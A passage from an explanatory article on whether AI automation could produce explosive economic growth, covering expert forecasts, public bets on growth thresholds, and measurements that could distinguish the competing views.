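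Some AI insiders forecast growth of this size. Moll and Imas cite forecasts of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30 percent or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies see rapid change around them and assume that the rest of the economy will follow.

### Bets on fast growth

Moll has also bet against explosive growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho will pay $240,000 if, in any quarter through 2033, American output per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year before. Otherwise, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will pay them $60,000. Both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent.

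Comparing output with its previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. But a single year of fast growth is enough to win the bet, so a temporary surge from partial automation would count just as the start of a singularity would. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where total growth is 15.4 percent, growth per person would be close to the bet's threshold.

An earlier bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, has a higher threshold and a longer deadline. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Such a rise in energy consumption would be a sign of physical expansion even if statisticians struggled to measure output.

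### Two disagreements behind one probability

A forecast of explosive growth after full automation combines the chance that full automation happens with the chance that explosive growth then follows. If one person puts these at 25 and 80 percent, and another puts them at 80 and 25 percent, both forecast a 20 percent chance overall. But if machines did take over every task, the first person should raise their estimate to 80 percent and the second only to 25 percent.

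Moll and Imas disagree with technologists mainly about the first judgement, over a period of 10 to 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and they accept that, in theory, automation removes the labour bottleneck. Acemoglu's low forecast depends on AI affecting few tasks, so it provides little evidence about an economy in which machines do every task.

At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This forecast is about ability, but full automation also requires that machines be cheap enough, that firms use them, and that robots do the physical work. Someone could accept these dates and still expect growth of 4 to 5 percent for several years afterwards.

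Estimates of the chance of explosive growth after automation also vary. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent, both assuming that AI could do the vast majority of tasks. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

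None of these estimates is clearly based on the assumption that machines do every task for no more than a person would cost. Much of the disagreement about consequences may therefore still be about whether some essential tasks would require people, as it partly was between Clancy and Besiroglu.

### Observations that would tell the positions apart

Some evidence could separate the two sides well before automation is complete. The table compares what each would lead us to expect.

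| Measurement | If human tasks keep limiting growth | If machines are removing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining human work that machines take over each year | Stays near the historical 1.7 percent | Rises to 10 percent or more |
| AI's share of the economy as AI gets cheaper | Levels off or shrinks, as with computers | Keeps rising |
| Labour's share of costs in the whole AI supply chain | Stays high | Falls towards zero |
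| Energy use and machinery output | Grow by a few percent a year | Eventually grow by 20 percent a year or more |

Progress may be easiest on the third row. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that researchers track the growth of AI closely but have made no serious attempt to estimate how much human labour goes into supplying it. They could study each input separately, including software, chip design, chip factories, data centres and electricity. If AI grew to a large share of the economy while its suppliers still needed many people, the labour bottleneck would have moved up the supply chain.

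Physical measurements also help because GDP could miss some of the benefits of AI, as Moll and Imas warn. If a free AI system replaced expensive legal advice, for example, people would be better off, but measured spending on lawyers would fall. A large rise in electricity use or machinery production would be easier to detect.

These measurements could show that growth was becoming explosive, but not that it was heading for a singularity. To establish that, researchers would need to know whether AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, even with a fixed supply of chips for experiments. They would also have to allow for the temporary acceleration while the economy shifts towards making machines. After that shift, construction times would be the most important measurement, because they limit how far growth can accelerate.
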